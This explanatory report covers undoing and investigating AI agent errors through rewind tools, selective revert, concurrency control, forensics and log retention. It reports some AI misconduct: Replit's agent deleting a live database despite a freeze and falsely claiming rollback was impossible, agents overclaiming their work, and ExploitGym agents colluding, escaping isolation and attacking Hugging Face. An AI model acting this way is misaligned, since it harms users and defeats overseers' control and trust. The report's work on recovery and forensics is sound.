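| Strategy | Tasks solved, GPT-5.4 | Tasks solved, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start again with notes on past failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue, with a safety check on each action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
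| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

For GPT-5.4 mini, the advantage over starting again was not statistically significant. In a separate test, the researchers continued each of 50 failed runs in two ways. AgentRewind rescued 30% of them, and continuing from the current state rescued 8%.

Restoring both the context and the files matters. When AgentRewind restored the context but not the files, GPT-5.4 solved only 43.9% of the tasks, fewer than with no rewinding, probably because the restored context no longer matched the files on disk. Restoring the files but not the context gave 65.9%, and leaving out the note gave 51.2%.

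An action can destroy what is needed to undo it, as happened in one task. The agent had to repair some software and keep six deliberately broken test files unchanged. In each run, it used a wrong setting that overwrote those files with valid ones. When the agent carried on, it later made new broken files, but they did not match the originals. Starting again restored the originals but lost the finished repairs. AgentRewind returned to the moment just before the mistake, kept the repairs and met all ten requirements.

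AgentRewind can't undo network requests, calls to outside services or changes in other running programs. It also leaves secret files and certain version-control data unchanged. It would be of limited use to the retailer, because the damage is mostly outside any folder and the retailer has no program to alert an agent that its order was wrong.

The note could, however, help keep the purchasing agent from forgetting its first order and placing another, a problem that L3M's rewinding would create. It could state that an order for 500 units has already gone out, if the agent remembers to include this. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) warns that notes can also carry over claims that the rewind has made false, such as the location of a file that no longer exists. The paper's system keeps general lessons and a history of past attempts but leaves out claims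 about the current state. It raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points over other methods.

### What coding agents' checkpoints leave out

Some coding agents already have a rewind feature, but with narrower coverage than AgentRewind. Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each of the user's prompts and can restore the files, the conversation or both. According to Anthropic, it keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. The checkpoints cover only changes made with Claude Code's own file-editing tools. They exclude:

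- files that a shell command changed, moved or deleted;
- most edits by subagents, the helper agents that Claude Code starts;
- most changes by the user or by other sessions running at the same time;
- files that are links to other files.

The first exclusion matters most for deletions, because agents often delete files with a shell command. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* gives the same warning to developers who build their own agents with its software kit, and CodeBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)* gives it for another coding agent. The second exclusion matters when several agents work together, since a rewind could undo the main agent's edits and leave its helpers' edits in place. Anthropic recommends Git for permanent history.

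Users may also misjudge what they can recover, especially if they ask the agent. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reported that it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent then told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed all versions of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

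As The Stack pointed out, Replit's quick-start guide stated that a rollback included database changes, which contradicted the agent's claim. The claim was therefore poor evidence of what Lemkin could recover, just as agents' reports are poor evidence of what they did. An operator can get better evidence by restoring a test copy before anything goes wrong.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically. It was also improving its rollback system and building a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation addresses the cause most directly, because an agent working on a development copy can't delete live data.

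Replit's rollback, like any other, discards every change made since the checkpoint, including the user's own edits. For the retailer, such a rollback would erase the record of the sale in e5 as well as the pack-size edit.

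## Reverting one agent's work after others have built on it

Restoring a snapshot of the retailer's systems from just before e1 would lose the pack-size edit made in e6. It would also remove the order for 500 units from the purchasing system. The supplier would still have the order and the retailer's money, so the goods would arrive with no order on record to match them to.

*EvoUndo* (2026) tests this situation on agents that modify their own harness. A recovery method must undo one change to the harness while keeping a legitimate change made later. Restoring even an exact copy of the full earlier state fails the test, because it also removes the later change. Methods that undid only the first change did worse when both changes affected the same structure, as e1 and e6 do in the inventory row.

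The alternative to a snapshot is selective revert, which removes one action and its consequences while keeping unrelated later work.

### Repairing the bad order step by step

A selective revert has five steps:

1. Identify the bad action.
2. Follow the recorded dependencies forward to find every action that used its results, directly or through another action.
3. Undo the affected changes in reverse order, so that nothing disappears while something else still depends on it.
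4. Run again any affected work that the retailer still wants, using corrected inputs.
5. List the effects that nobody can undo.

The bad action is e1. If the retailer recorded each field of the row separately, the dependencies look like this:

```
e1 reorder 500 --> e2 order --> e3 charge
                      |
                      +-------> e4 price cut --> e5 sale

e6 pack size (no link from e1)
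```

Working backwards from the ends of the branches gives:

| Event | Repair | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| e5 | Let the customer keep the bargain | The lost income |
| e4 | Restore the old price, unless someone has changed it since | Nothing, for later customers |
| e3 | Ask the supplier for a refund | A cancellation fee |
| e2 | Ask the supplier to cancel the order | 500 units, if the supplier refuses |
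| e1 | Set the reorder quantity back to 0, if it is still 500 | Nothing |
| e6 | Leave it alone | The correct pack size |

The retailer should pause its agents first, or the pricing agent might react to a half-finished repair. It may also have to depart from the strict order. For example, if the supplier's cancellation deadline is an hour away, the retailer should cancel before dealing with the sale.

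*Mnemosyne* (2026), a transaction system for AI-generated workflows, enforces the order by blocking any undo that would leave a valid record depending on a cancelled one. Under such a rule, the retailer would have to mark the sale as an accepted exception before restoring the price.

In the fourth step, the forecast agent reads the report again. A person should check its answer, because a live model call could repeat the mistake. Once the row contains 50 and the supplier has confirmed the cancellation, the purchasing agent can order 50 units, and the pricing agent can set a price based on 50 units due instead of 500. The final row has a reorder quantity of 50 and the corrected pack size.

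Some of the affected work may be worth keeping. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a method for repairing the consequences of an agent's faulty memories. Before planning a rollback, the method checks whether other trusted evidence supports each affected item. If a manager had separately requested 500 units for a promotion, the order would stand even though e1 was a mistake. The method repairs only the agent's own memory and records, so outside effects still need compensation.

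Rerunning work can also repeat its effects. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) removes a piece of information from an agent's state by returning to a checkpoint and replaying the later steps without it. During the replay, tools with lasting effects run only in simulation, and call identifiers prevent duplicates. This would keep the retailer from placing a second order, but the retailer would need a separate step to send the corrected order.

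The final list can be incomplete through no fault of the retailer. Suppose the supplier's agent had already ordered more stock from a manufacturer to replace the 500 units. Even if the supplier canceled e2 and refunded e3, its order with the manufacturer would remain, and nothing in the retailer's records would show it. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) uses the term "phantom compensation" for cases where an outside consequence survives after the effect that caused it has been compensated for.

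### How missing and surplus links spoil a repair

A repair depends on how completely and precisely the links were recorded. If nobody recorded that the purchasing agent read the reorder field, the search stops at e1, and the retailer corrects the row but leaves the order, the charge and the price cut in place. If the retailer recorded the whole row as one object, the search reaches e6, and the repair undoes the employee's good edit.

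The best measurements of this trade-off come from security research. In *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, Kim, Wang and colleagues compared their own recovery system, Retro, with an older one, Taser. Taser finds the files an attack may have affected and restores them. Its four settings differ in how many kinds of link they follow. In tests on six attacks, the setting that followed every link undid legitimate work each time, and the setting that followed the fewest missed part of the attack in four cases. For two of the six attacks, no setting gave a correct repair.

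Agents make it harder to record the right links. A model reads its whole context, so a graph that includes every possible influence connects nearly everything. A graph built only from what the agent visibly did can leave out influences. *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?* (2026) found that such graphs can fail when they omit alternatives the agent never visited. For example, if the purchasing agent chose a supplier from a list and opened only that supplier's page, the graph may have no link to a rival's price, even though a change in that price could alter the choice. Recording the directory of options restored one model to its full-context accuracy, but a second model remained less reliable.

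*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) marks an effect as unresolved when the evidence doesn't show whether the bad action caused it. In the paper's tests, this method missed no confirmed effects and included none wrongly. That result is less impressive if many effects stay unresolved, because a person has to check each one. For the retailer, though, asking the employee a short question about e6 would be much better than losing the edit.

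### Undo for an email server

Selective repair developed from attempts to give system operators something like a word processor's undo command. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built one for an email server. Suppose an operator sets up a spam filter incorrectly and it deletes good mail for two days. Restoring a backup would lose everything that arrived since. Their system instead works in three stages:

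1. Rewind restores all stored data to a point before the mistake.
2. Repair lets the operator change anything, such as the filter's settings.
3. Replay sends the logged mail and user commands through the repaired server.

The log sits in front of the mail server and records what each user asked for, not what the server did. Brown and Patterson defined 13 types of request, including delivering a message and renaming a folder. They gave messages and folders permanent identifiers because the server's message numbers could change after a repair.

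Replay may alter something a user has already seen. If replay removes a message, the system puts an explanation in the user's mailbox. If the user deleted a message after reading text that the repair has since changed, the system can cancel the deletion and let the user decide again.

In a test with 10,000 simulated users, the system added a median of 484 milliseconds to a mail-reading session. It needed an estimated 0.45 GB of log per 1,000 users per day. Rewinding took nearly ten minutes, mostly because of a workaround for the storage system. The storage system's built-in restore took eight seconds. Replay ran at only 1.3 times the speed of the original traffic, so repairing a busy day could take most of another day.

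### Running only the affected work again

Retro, a system from 2010, records how programs and files on a Linux machine affect one another and takes regular checkpoints of the files. To repair the damage from an attack, it replaces the attacker's action with a harmless one, restores the affected files and reruns later actions in their original order. It skips any action whose inputs haven't changed in a way that matters, so it doesn't have to replay everything.

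In one test, an attacker called Eve added an account to the password file, and an administrator then added an account for Alice to the same file. These two edits resemble e1 and e6. Retro removed Eve's account and kept Alice's. It didn't have to rerun Alice's later login, because the login depended only on her own entry.

Even in this simple case, removing Eve would have changed Alice's user number, because the command that created Alice's account picked the next free one. Retro would then have had to repeat Alice's entire session, so the researchers added a rule that tries to keep the original number.

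After an attack that changed the administrator's password, Retro repaired only one process and four files because it checked whether inputs had changed. Without that check, it would have repaired 430 processes and 274 files. Retro recovered from six of ten test attacks without help from a person. Two others needed a confirmation, and two required someone to redo work by hand.

Retro's recording slowed the machine by 35% to 127% and produced 4 to 150 GB of logs a day. The lower figures come from a website for submitting conference papers, where a spare processor core removed almost all the slowdown. Retro assumes that an administrator can identify the original bad action before the system deletes the relevant logs, and that the attacker hasn't altered the logs or the operating system's kernel.

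### Passing a repair to another organisation

Retro can't repair the supplier's machines. Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich (2013), in *Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services*, addressed this with Aire, which lets separate web services send each other four kinds of repair message:

| Message | Meaning | Possible use by the retailer or supplier |
|---|---|---|
| replace | Change an earlier request | Turn the order for 500 into one for 50 |
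| delete | Cancel an earlier request | Cancel the order |
| create | Add a request that should have happened | Add an order the retailer forgot |
| replace_response | Correct an earlier reply | Correct a wrong delivery date |

During normal operation, Aire gives each request and reply an identifier. A service that receives a repair message checks whether the sender may make the change, restores its own affected data and reruns the requests that depended on it. It then sends repair messages to any services it had passed bad data to. Aire has no central coordinator, and messages for an offline service wait until it returns.

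The main test of Aire used a login service, a question-and-answer forum and a code-sharing site. A wrong setting on the login service let an attacker join the forum as someone else and post code, which the forum copied to the code-sharing site. When the administrator cancelled the change to the setting, Aire removed the attacker's account, the post and the copied code. The forum reran only 105 of its 2,196 requests, which took 84 seconds, compared with 178 seconds for the original work. In a second run with the code-sharing site offline, Aire repaired the other two services immediately.

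Aire increased processor use on the forum by 19% to 30% and stored 6 to 9 KB per request. Adding a rule about who could request repairs took 55 lines of code across the three applications.

The harder requirement is that every affected service runs Aire. If one doesn't, Aire can only notify an administrator. The researchers controlled all three services in their test, so the test doesn't show whether companies would accept one another's repairs. A supplier that has already packed the goods has a good reason to refuse a "delete" message. Its rules for accepting repairs would probably resemble its cancellation terms, and the co-signed order would prove which request the retailer wants to change.

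### What changes when the software is a language model

Brown and Patterson could replay old requests because people outside the system had made them, and fixing a spam filter doesn't usually change what those people want. But an agent's request may result from the error. The logged request for e2 is "order 500", so replaying it after correcting the row would order 500 units again. The retailer has to rerun the purchasing agent instead.

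A fresh run can also introduce differences that spread to other agents. Aire records sources of randomness and reuses them, so a request behaves differently in the rerun only if its inputs have changed. The argument that its services eventually stop sending repair messages depends on this. A language model, however, may express the same decision in new words, and an exact comparison would count that as a change. If the forecast agent writes "50 units needed" instead of "reorder 50", every agent that read the old note might have to run again, and each could introduce more differences. Reusing the model's recorded answers doesn't help here, because the repair has changed the prompt.

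The retailer can limit this by having agents pass on structured values. If the purchasing agent receives only a quantity, the repair can compare the old and new quantities and stop if both are 50. Free text would require a judgement about whether two notes mean the same thing, which could be wrong. An agent's inputs are also harder to narrow than those of Alice's login, which needed only one line of a file.

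### Catching conflicts before agents finish

A repair is smaller if it happens while the agents are still working. Concurrency control coordinates simultaneous work so that the result matches what the agents would have produced by taking turns. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a cluster of machines running many services. One agent lists the services that have a faulty version of some software. Before it repairs them, a second agent makes a trial copy of one. The first agent then repairs only the services on its list, so the copy keeps the fault, though both agents report success. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have ended up without the fault.

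CoAgent gives the agents a fixed order at the start and lets them work at the same time. If an agent changes something that a later agent in the order has already read, CoAgent notifies the later agent. That agent uses its model to judge whether the change matters and corrects only the steps that relied on the old value. If two changes reach the system in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes and reapplies them without calling a model.

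To make this possible, each tool that changes something has three parts:

- "Prepare" saves what an undo will need, such as a copy of a database before deleting it.
- "Exec" makes the change.
- "Reverse" restores the earlier state.

When an agent commits, its work becomes final and CoAgent deletes the saved material needed to undo it. Some tools, such as those for payments and external emails, have no "reverse" part, so CoAgent rejects calls to them until every agent earlier in the order has committed.

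The retailer could put the forecast agent first, the purchasing agent second and the pricing agent third, and mark the ordering tool as unrecoverable. The purchase order would then wait for the forecast agent to commit. If the forecast agent noticed its error before committing and wrote 50, the purchasing agent would receive a notice and order 50. If it committed with 500 in the row, the bad order would go out. Lyu and colleagues assume that each agent would do its task correctly if it worked alone, so CoAgent is not meant to handle a misread report. By the next day, the material needed to undo e1 would also be gone.

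The researchers tested pairs of agents on ten combinations of office and cluster-repair tasks, with ten trials each:

| Method | Speed, compared with taking turns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 times | Correct in 13% of trials |
| Locks that make other agents wait | 1.04 times | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Restart an agent after a conflict | 0.93 times | 0.95 restarts per trial and 1.83 times the tokens |
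| CoAgent | 1.4 times | Accuracy within about 5% of taking turns, and 1.15 times the tokens |

Restarting an agent wastes all its earlier work. In the trial-copy case, CoAgent's second agent needed to change only one setting and finished the correction 6.4 seconds after the first agent's repair, while restarting took about 29 seconds.

The researchers chose every pair of tasks so that the agents would conflict, which makes the results a poor guide to ordinary work with few conflicts. They also tested only two agents at a time. In five of the 100 trials, an agent received the notice but misjudged whether it mattered. More agents would produce more notices, and so more chances for such a mistake.

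A separate test started with no tools and let another agent build them during 71 cluster-management tasks. All 12 of the tools it built that made changes had a working "reverse" part. Agents with these tools completed 63 tasks, while agents with an ordinary command shell completed 45. But Lyu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the guidance the tool list gave, so it isn't evidence for the value of undo. Cluster settings are also easier to reverse than purchases.

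### Other systems for agents that share data

Most alternatives check an agent's work just before it becomes final. In *Global Coherence* (2026), each proposed change carries a list of the versions it depended on. The system checks the list and writes the change in one step, rejecting the change if any listed version is out of date. If the lists are complete, the result is the same as if the agents had taken turns. The system would reject a purchasing agent's change if the agent had read 500 just before someone corrected the row to 50.

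Complete lists of what each agent read are hard to get. *S-Bus* (2026) reconstructs them from the agents' web traffic, but its guarantees cover only the reads it can observe. According to Lyu and colleagues, it could not observe 74% of the reads in one set of coding tasks. The agents' own reports were also unreliable. In the same project's tests, a human judge found that 49% of them claimed too much.

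Recording more can also cause trouble. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) leaves open whether systems should track reads by file, by function or by the agreed behaviour of an interface. If they track whole files, two agents working on unrelated functions in the same file appear to conflict, and one has to wait or redo its work. This is the pack-size problem again, but it arises before any damage is done.

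*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) focuses on actions that depend on work the system later cancels. Databases can cancel the dependent actions too, but an agent may already have sent an order or an email, so the paper argues for stopping dependent agents before their effects leave the system. If the retailer held its orders until each evening, it could cancel any that relied on a figure someone had since withdrawn. This would stop e2 only if someone noticed the 500 before then.

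## How investigators recover evidence from agent systems

Suppose the supplier refuses to take back the 500 units and the dispute goes to court. The retailer's engineers can show the judge their debug log, but the supplier will ask who has had access to it since the order and whether anyone has edited it. Engineers rarely face such questions when debugging, because they can usually rerun a test if a log entry looks wrong. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, distinguish forensics from debugging on the grounds that a forensic finding has to survive a challenge in court, before a regulator or from the other party to a contract.

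For the 500-unit order, an examiner would need:

- copies of the records from before the agents or a routine clean-up changed them;
- an order of events that doesn't rely on several machines' clocks agreeing;
- a hash of every file at the time of collection, so that others can check the copies later;
- a chain of custody, which is a written history of who collected each item, how they did so and who has held it since.

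The retailer should make its copies before it repairs anything. Writing 0 back to the reorder field corrects the row but also changes the evidence, and the agents' memory and settings keep changing while the agents run.

A hash meets only some of these needs. If a company registers a hash with an outside timestamping service, it can later show that the record existed by that time. But *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* points out that hashes may reach the service late or in batches, so the timestamps don't establish the order of events. The paper proposes a gateway that numbers the events and links each one to its predecessor. If the retailer exports the same log entry twice with its fields in a different order, the two hashes won't match, so it has to settle on one format before it hashes anything.

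### What OpenClaw leaves on disk

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people install on their own computers and message through services such as Telegram. It can send emails, run commands and control a web browser. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, carried out what they believe is the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant. They worked in three stages:

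1. They read OpenClaw's source code to find out where it stores data.
2. They installed it on a Linux virtual machine and copied the disk before and after each of a series of known actions. A program then listed the files that had appeared, vanished or changed.
3. They opened those files and compared the contents with what they had asked the agent to do.

They sort the traces into five "planes":

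| Plane | What OpenClaw left | What was missing or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | The reasoning text that the model's provider sent back | Any reasoning the provider withheld |
| Identity and configuration | Settings, older copies of the settings, and files describing the agent's role | The full tool descriptions sent to the model |
| Knowledge and recall | Memory files, a profile of the user and a search index | Edits that someone made without using the agent |
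| Communication and I/O | Messages with their times, and uploaded files | Sender details, on some channels |
| Actions and effects | Tool calls with their results, and the history of scheduled jobs | Runtime logs more than 24 hours old |

OpenClaw kept the request, the tool call and the result from a turn of the agent's loop, along with part of the reasoning behind the model's decision. It did not keep the text assembled for the model to read.

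Most of the evidence comes from the session transcript, a file in which each entry has an identifier and can point to a parent entry. An examiner can use these links and the entries' timestamps to reconstruct the order of events. If a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames its transcript, so the contents stay on the disk.

When OpenClaw's main agent gives work to a subagent, the subagent's transcript labels the instruction as coming from the "user". An examiner who read only that transcript could blame a person for an instruction the main agent wrote. OpenClaw's session index may identify the parent agent. A separate list of subagents can also help, but by default OpenClaw removes entries from it about an hour after creating them.

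Investigators can check the transcript against the runtime log. A tool call that appears in the log but not in the transcript suggests that someone has tampered with the transcript. OpenClaw deletes logs older than 24 hours when it starts, so an examiner who restarts it could destroy the log and should copy it first.

The missing context is the most serious gap. Gruber and Hilgert suggest approximating it from the memory files, the agent's edits to them, and transcript entries that mark where OpenClaw replaced older conversation with a summary. If the forecast agent had run on OpenClaw, this method might recover the report, because the transcript would contain the result of the tool call that opened it. But the method would not prove that the full report was still in the model's context when the model wrote 500.

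Repeating an experiment did not always leave the same traces. When asked to set a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks, so a missing scheduled job is weak evidence that nobody asked for a reminder. Settings files and folder layouts, however, stayed the same from run to run.

Gruber and Hilgert examined one program, OpenClaw, on one operating system. They left out main memory and network traffic, and did not test how long the traces last. They also knew what the agent had been asked to do, which an examiner of a real incident often won't know. To see whether their planes fit other systems, they compared them with published findings on two more, including AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for groups of agents. The earlier investigators of AutoGen had recovered no reasoning and no structured record of actions. AutoGen had dropped its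 runtime logging, and the investigators had not treated either kind of trace as a category of evidence. OpenClaw is a single agent with temporary helpers, so its fairly complete transcripts may be a poor guide to what a group of independent agents leaves behind.

### Which evidence disappears first

The OpenClaw examiners had the whole disk. Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that an investigation depends first on how much the investigator can reach, and describe three levels of access. White-box access includes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its training data. Grey-box access includes the prompts, logs, agent memory and tool records of a deployed system, but not the inside of the model. Black-box access includes only inputs, outputs and outward behaviour. The retailer would have grey-box access to its own agents if it rents their model, and black-box access to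 the supplier's agents.

They also rank evidence by how quickly it disappears, starting with the most short-lived:

| Evidence | What recovery depends on |
|---|---|
| 1. Memory of the chips running the model | Instruments installed before the incident |
| 2. The assembled context | Logging at the time of the model call |
| 3. Network and tool traffic in transit | A capture already running |
| 4. Main memory of the host machine | A prompt copy, and better tools for reading it |
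| 5. Logs of requests and replies | Whether logging was on |
| 6. The document store the agent searches | A snapshot before the documents change |
| 7. Saved tool records and agent memory | Whether the agent software keeps them |
| 8. Model weights | The company that holds them |
| 9. Training data and its history | The original developer |

An investigator should first collect the most short-lived evidence within reach, even if something lower in the table would be more informative. The top three items are usually lost unless someone prepared for an incident, and the last two usually stay with the model's developer, so the company that suffers the harm has to work mainly with the items in between.

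In an invented case, a financial firm's assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The model's provider, which has white-box access, links the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm shows that a suspicious document in its store doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself, which supports a medium-confidence conclusion. A regulator can show only that the harmful pattern exists, and discovers that the provider has already updated the model. The confidence levels are illustrative and don't come from a test.

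The retailer could face the same problem as the regulator. If the provider had changed the model without notice, resending the forecast agent's recorded prompt would test a different model from the one that wrote 500. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the exact model, settings and stored documents behind it. Providers also have no standard procedure for disclosing evidence, so outside investigators often depend on voluntary help. Nobody has yet evaluated the proposed process model across a set of real investigations.

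### How long model providers keep prompts and replies

A provider's servers receive the assembled context with each request, so the provider may have a copy even though OpenClaw doesn't keep one. Ezell and colleagues want the companies that develop and deploy agents to store complete inputs and outputs by default, for both the model and the software around it. The companies would keep these logs for an initial period and extend it if an investigation began. The initial period would be longer for agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions.

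Current terms cover the initial period but provide less than this. The table is based on OpenAI's *Your data* and Anthropic's *API and data retention* and *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. An API is the interface a company's software uses to send requests to a model.

| Service | What the provider keeps | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, standard terms | Abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and replies | Up to 30 days, with exceptions for law and safety |
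| OpenAI API, zero retention | No customer content in those logs, with narrow exceptions | Not applicable |
| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models | Prompts and replies | 30 days |
| Anthropic's other models, through the API | No conversation content by default | Not applicable |
| Anthropic's hosted Managed Agents | Session transcripts | Until the customer deletes them |
| Conversations flagged by Anthropic's safety systems | Inputs and outputs | Up to 2 years |

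Anthropic describes its standard terms in two ways. One description, *How long do you store my organization's data?*, states that the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, so a copy may still exist on day ten. The table uses the other, more recent description. Under either, an investigator should not expect an ordinary conversation to survive longer than a month.

If the retailer noticed the 500 units on the day they arrived, it could ask its provider to preserve any logs it still had. If the retailer found the error only at a quarterly stock count, the provider would probably have deleted its copy. Providers keep these logs mainly to detect misuse, so the retailer shouldn't rely on them as its archive.

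### Privacy and zero-retention contracts

Logs that help investigators can also expose customers' names, health details or trade secrets. The GDPR, the European data-protection law, requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, and stored prompts can be stolen. Some companies therefore sign zero-retention contracts, under which the provider generally doesn't store their prompts and replies after processing a request. Ezell and colleagues accept that these contracts may make a full investigation impossible, and suggest strict limits on who can have one.

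Providers have begun to limit zero retention. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day retention for its most capable models, even for customers with zero retention elsewhere. It argues that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of variations of a prompt hoping one gets past the safeguards. Staff can read the stored text only through a controlled process, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Such a log could also form part of a chain of custody. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, after written notice.

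Customers who want OpenAI to store their data in Europe must use zero retention or one of three other restricted arrangements. One of these encrypts the stored content and bars human review unless the law requires it. If a European retailer chose zero retention to protect its customers, OpenAI would have no copy of the forecast agent's prompt for investigators to recover.

A zero-retention contract binds only the provider, so the retailer can still keep a complete log of its own. But it loses the provider's copy, which could have been an independent check on the harness's log. The retailer could replace that copy by recording model traffic on a machine that its agents can't reach. It could delete these records after a fixed period, and suspend deletion as soon as someone reports a problem. Keeping only hashes would protect privacy better, but investigators couldn't recover the deleted text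 from them.

### When the EU's logging duties apply

The EU AI Act sets a longer minimum for some systems. High-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). Their providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). The same minimum applies to deployers, the organisations that use these systems (datenschutz notizen, *AI logging under the EU AI Act*). A deployer renting a model whose vendor keeps logs for only 30 days would have to keep its own logs to cover the other five months.

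These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days earlier. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the obligations for high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists automatic logging among the postponed duties and gives software for screening job applicants and scoring credit as examples of stand-alone high-risk systems. The retailer's purchasing agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so the retailer would have to decide how long to keep logs.

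Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, follows a different timetable. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that it has applied since 2 August 2026. But according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Section 1 contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear how much the reporting duty can require before December 2027.

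Once it does apply, a company will have little time to collect evidence. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* gives a general reporting limit of 15 days after the provider becomes aware of a serious incident. The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity rules require an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. A company that starts logging only after it discovers an incident will have little evidence to report under either set of rules.

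Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs. Pustozerova and colleagues give the example of an attacker who plants small changes over a long period, so that the earliest records expire before anyone notices. The Act also doesn't prescribe log fields for tool calls, memory changes or delegation, so a company could keep its logs for six months and still be unable to trace an order from one agent to another.

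### What an incident report should contain

Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to list what a report on an attacked agent should include. Several items come in pairs, one for what the design allowed and one for what happened. The retailer's mistake involved no attacker, but the researchers think their description of the agent could also suit accidents. Applied to e2, the pairs might read:

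| Element | Allowed by design | In the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Orders of up to 1,000 units without approval | An order for 500 without approval |
| Tools | Read inventory, place orders | Read the reorder field, placed one order |
| Agents involved | Forecast, purchasing and pricing agents | Forecast and purchasing agents, then the supplier's order agent |

The first row would show that the purchasing agent stayed within its permission, so the retailer might reconsider the limit as well as the agent. The list also includes the chain of delegation, the identity used for each tool call, all data the agents read and wrote, the source of outside data, and every message between agents. Ezell and colleagues had already asked for the exact versions of the model and tools, non-sensitive settings such as temperature, and redacted activity logs. The newer list further emphasizes memory,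 delegation and communication between agents, because an attack can enter through any of them.

A report with all these fields could itself cause harm. The fields include authentication tokens, and a working token could give a reader access to the retailer's systems. An identifier for the credential would usually be enough. An attacker might even cause an incident to force a competitor to disclose confidential information. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore separate what a company should log from what it should disclose. They favour fixed categories over free text in standard reports, with more detail for a court or for someone trying to reproduce the incident. If the categories are too fine, though, a rare combination could identify the company.

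Agents may also interfere with the evidence before anyone writes a report, as some tried to do during the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pustozerova and colleagues want tamper-resistant storage for the agent's context and memory, but they see ensuring complete reports as an open problem. They also haven't settled which fields should be compulsory, and they worry that companies that fear exposing trade secrets will report too little. They point to the EU's aviation rules as a possible model for Article 73. Those rules make reporting compulsory, remove identifying details and protect the person who reports from punishment.

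## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion as a test of agent records

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents that should have had no contact with one another or with the internet. Some of them had tasks that were probably impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. They left messages for one another on an internal server, found a way onto the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face's production systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages this way and about 700 of them joined the attack. Two of the three investigators work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety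 organisation.

### Linking the intrusion to OpenAI

Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later. By then the company could describe what the intruder had done. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous system of agents but states that the company did not know which model was behind it.

Hugging Face's fuller timeline, published on 27 July, covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters between 9 and 13 July. Much of the evidence came from a third party's sandbox on rented servers, which the agents had taken over and worked from. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that its staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox while stopping the intrusion, and later matched them with Hugging Face's server logs.

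The figure of 17,600 is therefore a count of recovered actions, with no estimate of how many are missing. It also includes work the agents did elsewhere. About 4,900 of the actions date from 9 and 10 July, before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, according to the daily totals in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the consultancy noze.

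OpenAI had seen signs of trouble on its own side weeks earlier. The technical report from OpenAI gives these dates:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to ExploitGym agents using an internal server as a message board. The test continues. |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity brings the server down, and responders find an unauthorised user on it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. |
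| 19 July | A new alert leads to ExploitGym agents inside OpenAI's own infrastructure. |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find that it matches. |

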